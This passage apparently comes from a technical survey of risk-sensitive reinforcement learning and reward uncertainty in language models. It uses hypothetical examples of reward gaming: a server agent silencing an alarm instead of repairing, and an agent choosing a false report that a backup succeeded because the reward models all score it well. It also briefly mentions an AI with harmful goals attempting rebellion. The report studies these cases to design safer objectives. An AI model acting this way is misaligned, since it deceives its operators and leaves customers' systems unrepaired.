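| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 57.6% | 5.85 | 1.40 |
| Barrier without the learned part | 40.4% | 59.6% | 6.76 | 1.16 |
| Combined method | 88.2% | 7.8% | 16.25 | 2.53 |

The combined method also failed to reach the goal in time on 4% of runs. It raised the average reward because collisions were so common that avoiding them gained more reward than the delay lost. The barrier alone did no better than plain reinforcement learning, so limiting the lower tail was not enough by itself.

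The robot took 2.8 times as long on average. That figure may exaggerate the slowdown, because the plain agent's times either include many runs cut short by collisions or come only from the runs it could manage. The spread of the times is more informative. If the robot had moved 2.8 times as slowly in every run, the standard deviation of its times would have risen from 1.27 to about 3.5, but it rose to 7.36. In a second test, with larger obstacles, it rose to 6.29, where a uniform slowdown would give about 3.2. The robot therefore seems to have slowed down much more in some runs than in others. Confirming that those were the dangerous runs would require plotting its speed against the number of obstacles nearby.

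Recent work on self-driving cars also favours the lower-tail mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) gives a reason that applies to many AI agents. When a run either includes a collision or doesn't, the distribution of total reward has a high peak for good driving and a low one for collisions. The aim is to shrink the low peak, but optimising the 10th percentile gives the agent no incentive to do so once fewer than 10% of runs end in a collision, and a collision rate just under 10% would be unacceptable on a road. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also uses the lower-tail mean, for traffic in which other drivers behave unpredictably, and likewise averages the lower-tail estimates of several critics.

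A tester could check whether a car trained on a low quantile is cautious only where it needs to be by comparing how long it waits at junctions with a clear view and at junctions where a parked van hides the traffic. The two sets of junctions should have the same average delay from other cars, and a car trained on the mean can serve as the control.

### What caution cost

In several of these experiments, the cautious agent earned a higher average return than the agent trained to maximise the average. No policy can have a higher average than the best mean-maximising policy, so the agent trained on the mean must have fallen short of it. The comparison therefore reflects how well each agent learned rather than a general benefit of caution, and it doesn't show how much average return caution gives up.

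In Hopper, whether caution appears to help depends on the baseline. The cautious TD3 agent scored about 1 point higher on average than TD3 trained on the mean, and 4 points higher in the worst fifth of runs. But another actor-critic method in the same experiment, also trained on the mean, scored 105 on both measures, beating the cautious agent by 4 points on average and about 6 in the worst fifth. An engineer should therefore compare a cautious agent with the best mean-trained agent available, even if the two use different algorithms.

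Moghimi and Ku's cleanest measurement of the drawback of caution comes from a portfolio task. The agents divided money between a US share fund, a gold fund and cash, and learned only from recorded runs of an agent that sought high returns. Each run covered 63 trading days. All the agents used the same algorithm and differed only in how they divided the weight between the average outcome and the mean of the worst 20% of outcomes. The scores come from later years not used in training.

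| Weight on the average | Average score | Worst 20% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 97.7 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 96.3 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 94.3 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| 0% | 87.4 | 33.2 |
| Equal split, no learning | 89.0 | 40.8 |

Reducing the weight on the average from 100% to 20% lowered the average by about 15 points and raised the worst fifth by about 30. In returns, the average fell by roughly 1.6 percentage points per three-month run, and the worst fifth improved by about 3.2 points. Most of the change came between weights of 40% and 20%, so a designer who tried only weights of 40% or more would have underestimated both the loss and the gain. With no weight on the average, results varied so much between training runs (by 41 points in the worst fifth) that the effect of going from 20% to zero is unclear.

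An equal split between the three assets had the best lower tail, and a higher average than either of the two most cautious agents. As with volatility scaling, a rule that needs no training beat the learned policy. Moghimi and Ku explain that the recorded agent traded aggressively and rarely held a balanced portfolio, so the new agents had few examples of one to learn from. Similarly, a server agent trained on the logs of engineers who never asked for help would have no examples of asking to learn from, whatever its objective.

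Adding the tail measure to one method that learns from recordings also lowered Hopper's average score from 68 to 54 and its score for the worst fifth from 57 to 43. Moghimi and Ku suspect the cause is noisy estimates of the low quantiles, which rest on few runs. Both scores varied widely between training runs, but an operator can't assume that a lower average reward means a safer policy.

### Failures rarer than the quantile level

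The random penalties for HalfCheetah are too frequent to show whether a low-quantile agent ignores rare failures. An agent that maximised the 20th percentile could exceed the speed limit on two steps per run without affecting its objective, because the chance of a penalty would be 19%. A third fast step would raise that chance to 27% and lower the 20th percentile. An agent that ran at full speed throughout would typically receive about 20 penalties. Collisions affected the objective even more in the test with 30 obstacles, since the plain agent collided in more than half of its runs.

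The moving-point task is closer to a test of rare failures, and its results suggest that a quantile would not have reflected some of the danger. Ma and colleagues report averages over the worst 25% and the worst 10% of runs, so subtraction gives the average over the runs in between.

| Objective | Worst 10% of runs | Next 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −13.61 | −8.48 |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 10% | −10.80 | −9.07 |

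The cautious agent did better in the worst tenth of runs but worse in the next-worst 15%, probably because of its detours. The average over those 15% is the average of the quantiles between the 10th and 25th percentiles, so the agent that ignored risk must have had the higher quantile for some τ in that range. A designer who chose between the two agents by such a quantile would have picked the one that incurred more penalties.

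A small change to the HalfCheetah task would test this directly. Suppose each step above the limit had a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing 35,000 units, instead of a 10% chance of losing 70. The average penalty per fast step would still be 7, so an agent that maximises the mean would have the same reason to slow down. But an agent that ran too fast for all 200 steps would be penalised in only 3.9% of runs. The run at its 10th percentile would have no penalty, so an agent that maximised the whole-run 10th percentile would have no reason to obey the limit. The lower-tail mean, taken over the worst 10% of runs, would fall by more than 13,000.

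The test would also show whether an agent can learn from so few failures. Moghimi and Ku trained their robots for a million steps. A robot that ran above the limit the whole time would receive about 100,000 penalties in the original task but only about 200 in the new one. With so few examples, an agent that optimised the lower-tail mean might also break the limit. To check whether the objective or the shortage of examples was the cause, the tester could repeat the training in a simulator that produces the penalty more often and corrects for this with weights. The extra examples should make the lower-tail agent slow down, while the 10th-percentile agent should keep running too fast.

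## Language models, where the reward is itself uncertain

An investor can count the money at the end, but nobody can count the quality of an answer. Developers therefore train a language model on a score. Sometimes a program produces the score by checking the answer. Often it comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is taken to be

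e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A quantile objective helps if the score ranks outcomes correctly but has an arbitrary scale. It can't correct a score that ranks outcomes wrongly, and it may lead the agent to exploit the error more.

### When the scale doesn't matter

Toxicity scores show how arbitrary a scale can be. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) reports a toxicity classifier's raw scores, while *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports probabilities from the same classifier. If all of one model's answers have a raw score of 1, each has a 0.73 probability of being acceptable. If half of another model's answers score 4 (0.98) and half score −1 (0.27), the second model has the higher average raw score (1.5 against 1) but the lower average probability (0.63 against 0.73).

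| Measure | Steady model | Variable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean raw score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean probability | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10th percentile, raw score | 1 | −1 |
| 10th percentile, probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

A different model ranks first by mean on each scale. The steady model ranks first by 10th percentile on both, because a strictly increasing rescaling doesn't change a ranking by quantile, so the designer doesn't need to know which scale is right.

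This advantage disappears once an agent adds up scores over several steps. Suppose one agent scores 4 on each of two steps and another scores 0 and then 9. There is no randomness, so every quantile equals the total. The totals are 8 and 9, so the second agent is better. If the designer had recorded the square root of each score, the totals would be 4 and 3, and the first agent would be better.

Even for single answers, the usual training method violates the condition. RLHF subtracts a penalty from the score when the model drifts from its original behaviour, and both Chaudhary's and Liu's teams include this penalty in what they optimise. Doubling every score would halve the penalty's relative weight, so the best policy would change even though the ranking of answers stayed the same.

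Rescaling cannot restore a harm that the score omits. If two repairs both score 8 but one exposes customers' passwords, they still tie on any other scale. A low quantile can also favour an action that exploits a flaw in the score, because an exploit that works every time scores as consistently as a safe action. Suppose that a proper repair scores 9 on 85% of nights and 3 on the rest, while silencing the alarm without repairing anything scores 7 every night. An agent that maximises the mean repairs the server, because 8.1 is more than 7. An agent that maximises the 10th percentile silences the alarm, because 7 is more than 3.

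### Three kinds of spread

"The 10th percentile of the score" is ambiguous for a language model, because at least three things can vary.

| What varies | Source of a low score | Caution this would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | A difficult or hostile request | More training effort on such requests |
| Sampled answers to one prompt | An unlucky draw from the model's own answers | More consistent answers |
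| Reward models | An answer that one of the models scores badly | Avoiding answers on which the models disagree |

A low quantile over prompts requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which preference data don't provide. People compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward model could therefore arbitrarily score good answers to one prompt below bad answers to another. Classifiers and automatic checkers avoid this problem. Even with comparable scores, a plain quantile would not measure performance on the hardest prompts if they made up less than τ of the total.

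With a fixed scorer and a single prompt, the policy with the best mean gives the highest-scoring answer every time. Its score is always the maximum, so it is also best for every quantile and for the lower-tail mean. These objectives differ only while something keeps the answers random, such as incomplete training or the penalty for drifting from the original model. But when an agent acts in the world, the same command can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Experiments that score only text can't show how a model handles this risk.

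When reward models disagree about an answer, the objective responds to uncertainty about the score itself. This comes closest to the caution the operator wants on an unfamiliar server, because the models may disagree most about answers unlike those in their training data.

### Difficult prompts and unlucky answers

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxicity. The algorithm first learned from all the runs in each batch, which covered many prompts, and then gradually restricted training to the lowest-scoring runs. This approximates optimising the lower-tail mean over prompts and answers together. A hostile prompt tends to produce a low score whatever the model does, so difficult prompts probably make up much of the tail.

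For the most negative film reviews, the average score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The RLHF scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between the three training runs, so the difference between the two RLHF versions is not conclusive. The toxicity results are clearer. On two sets of difficult prompts, the score rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, and scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs. In a single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the film review score also rose, from −1.51 to −1.11.

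In one published example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which scores much higher than the ordinary model's muddled continuation. The classifier measures how positive the text is, regardless of whether the review makes sense, so training harder on the lowest scores taught the model to contradict the reviewer. The risk-averse model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews (its perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4).

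Liu and colleagues define the lower tail separately for each prompt, over the model's possible answers, and then average over prompts. They trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can adjust its caution after training. A small extra network predicts the threshold below which an answer belongs to the tail. The main experiments used a language model with only 70 million parameters. The table compares the adjustable model with models trained by Chaudhary's method at a fixed risk level. Higher scores are better.

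| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the film reviews, training on the worst 10% improved the tail but lowered scores nearer the average. On the safety task, it improved both. As with the robots, this suggests that the less cautious model had not fully learned the task.

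The sizes of these effects are doubtful, however. For the model trained on the worst 90%, the published average scores are 0.69 over the worst 60% of answers and 0.89 over the worst 80%. The answers in between would then have to average 1.49, which is impossible because film-review scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the plain mean.

The adjustable setting looks more promising. The model performed about as well at risk levels between those used in training as at the trained levels, and it needed only about 1% more parameters. Describing the risk level in the prompt of a model without this training worked far less well, with a safety score of 0.98 for the worst 20%. Liu and colleagues also used a larger language model to judge the answers, and it rated the adjustable model above the original in nearly every safety comparison. An operator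 could therefore use one model for both casual conversation and medical questions, if the score measures the relevant harm.

Finding rare bad answers takes many samples, and a method that keeps only the worst 1% of them discards the other 99%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second sampler to produce low-scoring answers more often, so that the main model gets more training in avoiding them. This method finds only failures that receive low scores.

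A developer can also control tail risk after training. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that use held-out examples to set a limit with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the held-out ones.

### Hard questions and lucky attempts

For mathematical questions, a low-tail objective can make a model explore more. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a problem with GRPO, a common training method that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from its hardest questions.

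*RiskPO* combines the answers to five questions into a bundle, which scores between 0 and 5. The lowest-scoring fifth of bundles gets extra weight, the middle three fifths get ordinary weight, and the objective leaves out the top fifth. A wrong answer to a hard question can share a bundle with correct answers to other questions, so bundle scores usually differ and the model can learn from the differences.

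On six sets of hard mathematical questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% after this training, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best of the other methods. About 60% of the advantage over DAPO comes from two 30-question competition papers, on which the new method gave three more correct answers in total. Bundling also raised the average on easier questions, from 65.8% without bundles to 68.3% with bundles of five.

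Ren and colleagues also trained a version that gave the extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. Its answers quickly became less varied, while the low-tail version kept trying different solutions. On one test, the high-scoring version's accuracy rose only from 52% to 54%, compared with 52% to 56% for the low-tail version. Because the low-tail version had to answer every question, it had no safe action and could reduce failures only by solving more problems. If declining to answer had earned a modest, certain reward, the same emphasis on failure might have taught the model to decline.

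*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) instead aims at the upper tail, arguing that a model needs a risk-seeking objective to explore beyond the narrow range of answers it starts with. This need not contradict the *RiskPO* result, which concerns the lower tail over questions rather than the upper tail over attempts at one question. The upper tail over attempts rewards an occasional success, which matters most when the question is hard. For example, if a developer wants at least one correct answer in ten attempts, raising the success rate of each attempt from 10% to 11% increases the chance of this by 3.7 percentage points, while going from 90% to 91% adds almost nothing. Both objectives therefore direct training towards hard questions.

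*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy depends on the number of attempts. One policy averages a reward of 6 and another averages 5. If the developer keeps the better of two answers, the first still averages 6 but the second averages 7.5. These figures would result if the first policy always earned 6 and the second earned 0 or 10 with equal probability. In that case, an agent maximising a low quantile of reward would choose the first policy.

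Optimising the upper tail suits tasks in which a checker can discard failed attempts before they do harm, such as proving a theorem. It is a poor objective for an agent on a live server, where a failed attempt can delete data before an operator can discard it. An agent trained with an upper-tail objective for reasoning and a low-tail one for actions would need a clear boundary between reasoning and actions.

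### When reward models disagree

A language model can learn to produce answers that a reward model scores too highly, and further training then raises the score without improving the answers. Developers try to prevent this by training several reward models and trusting an answer only if all of them score it well. The hypothetical scores below show where this works and where it fails.

| Answer from the server agent | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Lowest |
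| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, ordinary report | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Odd report padded with technical terms | 9.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| False claim that the backup succeeded | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 |

If the agent can choose only between the first two answers, it picks the odd report when it maximises the mean score and the correct one when it maximises the lowest score. If the false claim is also available, an agent maximising the lowest score picks that instead, because all three models make the same mistake about it.

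*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested small reward models trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. With ensembles, performance stayed stable over 10,000 training steps. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors but did not end it, because the members shared error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members had been through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when the members differed only in the final stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why adding members averages out independent errors while the ensemble still converges on any bias they share.

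Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, and disagreement may not reliably indicate ignorance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using disagreement to choose examples for human labelling worked no better than choosing at random.

Small ensembles also make τ a coarse control. With five reward models, each accounts for 20% of the distribution, so every τ up to 0.2 gives the lowest score. At τ = 0.1, the result is the lowest score unless the ensemble has at least eleven models. The models also need a common scale, since otherwise a model whose scores are always low would determine every result. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which uses the lowest score in an ensemble, fixes the scale's zero point by setting the average true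 reward for each prompt to zero.

Another approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from a single score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this when choosing the best of several answers, using

adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty.

If the errors are normally distributed and the uncertainty is their standard deviation, λ = 1.28 gives the 10th percentile. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) chooses the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, which is also a low quantile of the possible scores. It proves that the expected loss from choosing the wrong answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution.

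People can also disagree about how good an answer is, which leaves the reward uncertain even when the reward model is accurate. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model to predict 19 quantiles of people's ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. Dorka then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on these predictions, using an exponential utility function that gives low ratings more weight. The 5th to 25th percentiles of its scores were higher than those of a model trained on the mean, and its average was about the same. The reward model used in training also scored both language models, so the result doesn't show that people would have found fewer bad answers.

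Dorka's method of combining the qualities is also questionable, because it uses a weighted average of their 10th percentiles as the 10th percentile of the overall rating. This is correct if the qualities rise and fall together, but it exaggerates the risk if raters who find an answer less safe tend to find it more helpful.

Conservative training can make reward exploitation worse in later training. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), reasoning models first learned from a fixed set of examples under a rule that kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained under stricter versions of the rule exploited the reward model more when they later learned from their own answers. The experiment didn't use a quantile objective, but a developer who plans a second stage of training should test for exploitation again after that stage.

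### Agents trained to avoid risk

Some recent work aims to make language-model agents cautious about their own money and other resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that this caution would make an AI with harmful goals more likely to accept a modest payment than to attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that training can make language models follow several chosen utility functions.

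Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to follow the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is a gain in dollars. An agent with this utility values a coin flip for $100 at about $38. Its choices don't depend on its existing wealth or on unrelated risks, whereas a power cut can change what a low-quantile agent chooses. The table compares this target with an exact 10th-percentile agent on the four examples that the researchers included in some of the training descriptions.

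| Certain amount | Gamble | Target choice | Choice at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 50% chance of $100 | Certain amount | Certain amount |
| $5 | 75% chance of $600 | Gamble | Certain amount |
| $3,000 | 10% chance of $100,000 | Certain amount | Certain amount |
| $150 | 95% chance of $2,000 | Gamble | Gamble |

By this standard, the low-quantile agent is too cautious about the $600 gamble. But it would accept a 95% chance of gaining $2,000 with a 5% chance of losing $10,000, which the target agent would refuse.

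The researchers wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character. They then trained each model to imitate a copy of itself that had a description in its prompt, without showing the model being trained that description. They trained on 960 open-ended situations and kept menus with numerical probabilities only for testing. They also tested the models in other formats, such as choosing through a software tool or dividing a budget freely.

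In these formats, the best students based on the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. For the two Gemma models, training directly on menus worked as well or better. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact attitude to risk. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

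Some of the tests penalise agents that refuse good gambles, so an agent can't succeed by always taking the certain amount. But its correct choices could still reflect differences in the average payoff. In the four examples above, an agent could ignore the spread and still choose correctly by gambling only when the average payoff was at least five times the certain amount.

The training also wouldn't necessarily protect a customer's data. Under the descriptions, the model should be cautious with its own resources but follow a user's preferences when handling the user's resources. If the user wants the highest average outcome, the trained server agent should therefore pursue it.

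None of these studies shows a language-model agent becoming more cautious specifically when outcomes vary more. To test for this, a developer could offer an agent a choice between $40 for certain and a coin flip that pays either $50 − s or $50 + s, which averages $50 for every s. An agent that maximises the mean always flips the coin. One with Dhoot and colleagues' utility switches to the $40 once s exceeds about 45, and one that maximises the 10th percentile switches once s exceeds 10. An agent that has only learned to avoid gambles takes the $40 at every s. The developer could then repeat the test with real tool calls whose results vary, because a model may choose correctly between written options but behave differently when it acts.

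## When deployment differs from training

The theory assumes that the agent knows the distribution whose low quantile it raises. In practice, a critic estimates the 10th percentile from the runs it trained on. If the world then changes, the agent's true 10th percentile can fall sharply even if the agent maximises that estimate perfectly. Lowering τ doesn't help, because it only selects a lower point on the same outdated distribution.

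Markets change too, so Baruník and colleagues refit their policies every two years on all the data so far. (Starting with ten years of data and refitting every year made little difference.) Policies refitted this way adapt slowly, because a change that begins just after a refit has no effect on them for two years, and by the last refit the newest two years make up only about 6% of the data.

An investor can live with that delay. Later years may win back the money lost in a bad one, and the investor can learn about risks without taking them by watching the daily returns of all eleven factors, including those the policy didn't hold. The server agent can't restore a customer's data, and it can learn what a repair does to a new kind of server only by trying it. After n independent repairs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), so even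 300 clean repairs are consistent with a rate of 1%. The count starts again after each major change to the servers. Refitting therefore comes too late if even one severe failure is unacceptable.

### Randomness and ignorance

A quantile critic learns the randomness of outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty), which more data won't reduce. It has no measure of ignorance about the odds (epistemic uncertainty), which more data does reduce, because its training loss depends only on outcomes that have occurred. For example, an engineer who has repaired the same kind of server a thousand times knows the odds well but still can't tell how the next repair will go. If she then faces a new kind of server, she doesn't know the odds either.

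Suppose the server agent trains on versions 1 to 4 of some software. Repairs earn 8 on average on every version, and their results become more predictable with each version. Version 6 then comes out with a rewritten storage system. The critic has no data on it, so it extrapolates the trend and predicts that repairs will still earn 8 on average, with even less variation. But a repair on version 6 actually destroys the customer's data 30% of the time.

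| Version | 10th percentile of repairing | 90th percentile | Choice at τ = 0.1 if asking earns 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 11.2 | Ask |
| 2 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Repair |
| 3 | 5.6 | 10.4 | Repair |
| 4 | 6.0 | 10.0 | Repair |
| 6, critic's estimate | 6.8 | 9.2 | Repair |
| 6, in reality | −100 | 9.2 | Ask |

The agent is least cautious on the server it has the least information about. If the critic's estimated distribution for version 6 is normal, its standard deviation is 0.94 and its 0.1th percentile is 5.1, so even an agent with τ = 0.001 would repair. The estimated mean of the worst 1% of outcomes is 5.5, so an agent that optimised that mean instead would also repair.

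A critic's estimate of the spread can also be wrong in situations that came up many times in training. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained agents with three kinds of distributional critic on three small video games. Prasad looked for states in which the critic's estimates implied a trade-off in risk between the two best actions, then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action. In the 2% of states with the largest estimated trade-offs, the restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of the trade-offs, depending on the game and the critic. The restarts did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states tested. In some of these states, the ball was already lost and every restart ended with the same total, but the critic's distributions for the two actions were wide and differed from each other.

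The same kind of critic did well in a simple corridor game where the input showed how risky each gamble was. The test confirmed 97% of the states, and the estimated and true trade-offs had a correlation of 0.92. Critics can therefore learn risk when it is large and visible. In the three video games, the critic's errors were mostly false alarms, but these still led to bad choices. In one game, following the critic's lower-tail mean picked the action that was actually safer in 81% of the states tested, against 44% for an agent that ignored risk. In another, it picked the safer action in only 34%, against 63% for the agent that ignored risk. Prasad found no general way to tell in advance whether following the critic would help or hurt, and training on the lower-tail mean didn't fix the estimates.

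### Several critics instead of one

One way to detect ignorance is to train several critics separately and measure how much their estimates differ. Training makes the estimates converge where data are plentiful, but nothing makes them converge elsewhere. Five critics might estimate the 10th percentile of a repair as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
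| Version 4 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| Version 6 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.82 |

An agent that used only the average would still repair version 6. But if the agent subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from each average, it gets 5.8 for version 4 and 4.5 for version 6, so it repairs version 4 and asks about version 6.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, developed an early version of this method for a simulated truck that has to cross a junction:

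1. They train ten critics with different starting weights. Each critic's output includes a second network whose random weights never change. Training cancels the effect of this network where there are data and leaves it in place elsewhere, which keeps the critics apart in unfamiliar situations.
2. Each critic receives each new experience with a probability of one half, so the critics learn from different samples.
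3. In use, the agent averages the critics' distributions and takes the variance of the result as its measure of randomness. The variance between the critics' mean estimates is its measure of ignorance.
4. If either variance exceeds a limit, a backup rule stops the truck before the junction. If the truck can no longer stop in time, it follows the agent's choice after all.

To test for ignorance, Hoel and colleagues trained the truck on crossing cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, then raised the top speed to 25. Without a limit on ignorance, collisions increased sharply. A strict limit reduced them almost to zero, although more runs ended with the truck still waiting. The critics in this test estimated only means. They also tried the full quantile version in familiar traffic.

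| Limits in force | Collisions | Crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Randomness | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Randomness and ignorance | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Nearly all of the delay came from the limit on randomness. The limit on ignorance cost little in familiar traffic, as it should.

Critics can give similar estimates of an action's mean outcome but different estimates of its worst outcomes, so newer methods compare more of the distribution. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures disagreement across all the quantiles. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) calculates a confidence bound for each quantile of the cost and averages the bounds over the tail. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which concerns electricity networks, adds a training term that pushes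 the critics' estimates apart to keep them from converging.

For self-driving cars, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* replaces the sudden switch to a backup rule with a safety constraint that adjusts gradually to the agent's uncertainty. It reports a better balance of safety and speed than competing methods, including in unfamiliar traffic. Its measure of total uncertainty is √(randomness² + ignorance²), where both terms are standard deviations in the lower tail. An operator should log the two terms separately, because only ignorance is a reason to collect more data.

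Ensembles don't always work. When Prasad averaged five critics, the share of refuted trade-offs fell from 95% to 57% in one game but only from 100% to 98% in another. That experiment tested averaging, not whether disagreement gives a useful warning. Critics can also share a mistake, as reward models do. If the server agent's inputs don't include the version number, version 6 may look just like version 4, and all five critics will agree.

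### Learning from fixed records

Ignorance does more harm when an agent learns only from recorded data, because it can't try an action to correct an estimate that is too high. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate also tends to pick one that the critic has overestimated. A common remedy is to train several critics and use the lowest of their estimates for each action.

Taking the lowest estimate separately for each action can be too pessimistic. Suppose one critic estimates the values of two repairs as 9 and 1, and another estimates them as 1 and 9. Under either critic's estimates, choosing between the repairs at random is worth 5 on average. But the lowest estimate for each repair is 1, so the usual rule values the random choice at 1 as well.

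*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) avoids this by considering the estimates for all actions together. Its best-performing sets of plausible values are ellipsoids around the critics' average, large enough to cover 90% of the critics. The agent assumes the worst combination of values inside the ellipsoid. The table compares the two rules on a small navigation problem called RiverSwim and on a simulated moon landing. A score of 100 matches the best possible policy in RiverSwim and, in the moon landing, a reference policy trained on the mean.

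| Amount of data | RiverSwim, lowest estimate | RiverSwim, ellipsoid | Moon landing, lowest estimate | Moon landing, ellipsoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 47 | 60 | 69 | 97 |
| 10 times as much | 96 | 98 | 93 | 101 |
| 100 times as much | 99 | 100 | 98 | 104 |

The advantage shrinks as the data grow. This kind of pessimism fades as the agent learns, whereas a low τ keeps an agent cautious about randomness however much it knows. Chenreddy and Delage apply pessimism to the mean, but a designer could combine the two approaches by applying it to estimates of a low quantile.

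More records help only if they cover the right situations. Cheng and colleagues' error bound shrinks with more data because they assume n samples of every action in every state, but real records have gaps. In a machine-replacement problem that Chenreddy and Delage describe, for example, a cautious operator replaces machines early, so even a very long record contains little data on old ones.

### What the lower-tail mean guards against

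The lower-tail mean offers some protection against change, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) explains how much. For a total reward X, the lower-tail mean equals

min E[wX], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/τ and E[w] = 1,

where an adversary chooses a weight w for each outcome. A weight of 2 makes an outcome twice as likely, and the second condition keeps the probabilities adding up to one. At τ = 5% the largest weight is 20. The lower-tail mean is therefore the worst average reward that can result if any outcome may become up to 20 times as likely.

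An earlier example had an action that ordinarily earns 1 but costs 1,000 with a probability of 1%. The adversary raises that probability to 20%, and the average becomes

0.2 × (−1,000) + 0.8 × 1 = −199.2,

which matches the earlier lower-tail mean. A designer can read this as a guarantee. If failures become up to 20 times as common after release but cost no more than before, the average reward won't fall below −199.2.

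The guarantee does not cover failures that never occurred in training, because multiplying their zero probability by 20 still gives zero. It also does not cover known failures that become more severe. The plain quantile gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often outcomes fall below a threshold but not how far below. If every outcome below the 5th percentile becomes twice as likely, up to 10% of runs will end below it.

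Over a whole run, the factor of 20 limits how much the adversary can raise the probability of the complete sequence of events. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an example at τ = 0.1, where the limit is a factor of 10 and the adversary uses all of it to raise the probability of one bad turn from 0.1 to 1. The good turn then has a probability of zero in the adversary's version. An earlier algorithm still optimised for the worst possible outcome after the good turn, which reduced reward without improving the lower-tail mean. Maximising the average reward in such branches fixes this, as long as the lower-tail mean for the run stays the same.

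A designer who doubts the probabilities can optimise the worst lower-tail mean over a set of possible probability distributions, as in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024). Whether this protects against unseen failures depends on whether the set includes distributions in which they occur.

### Allowing for outcomes never seen

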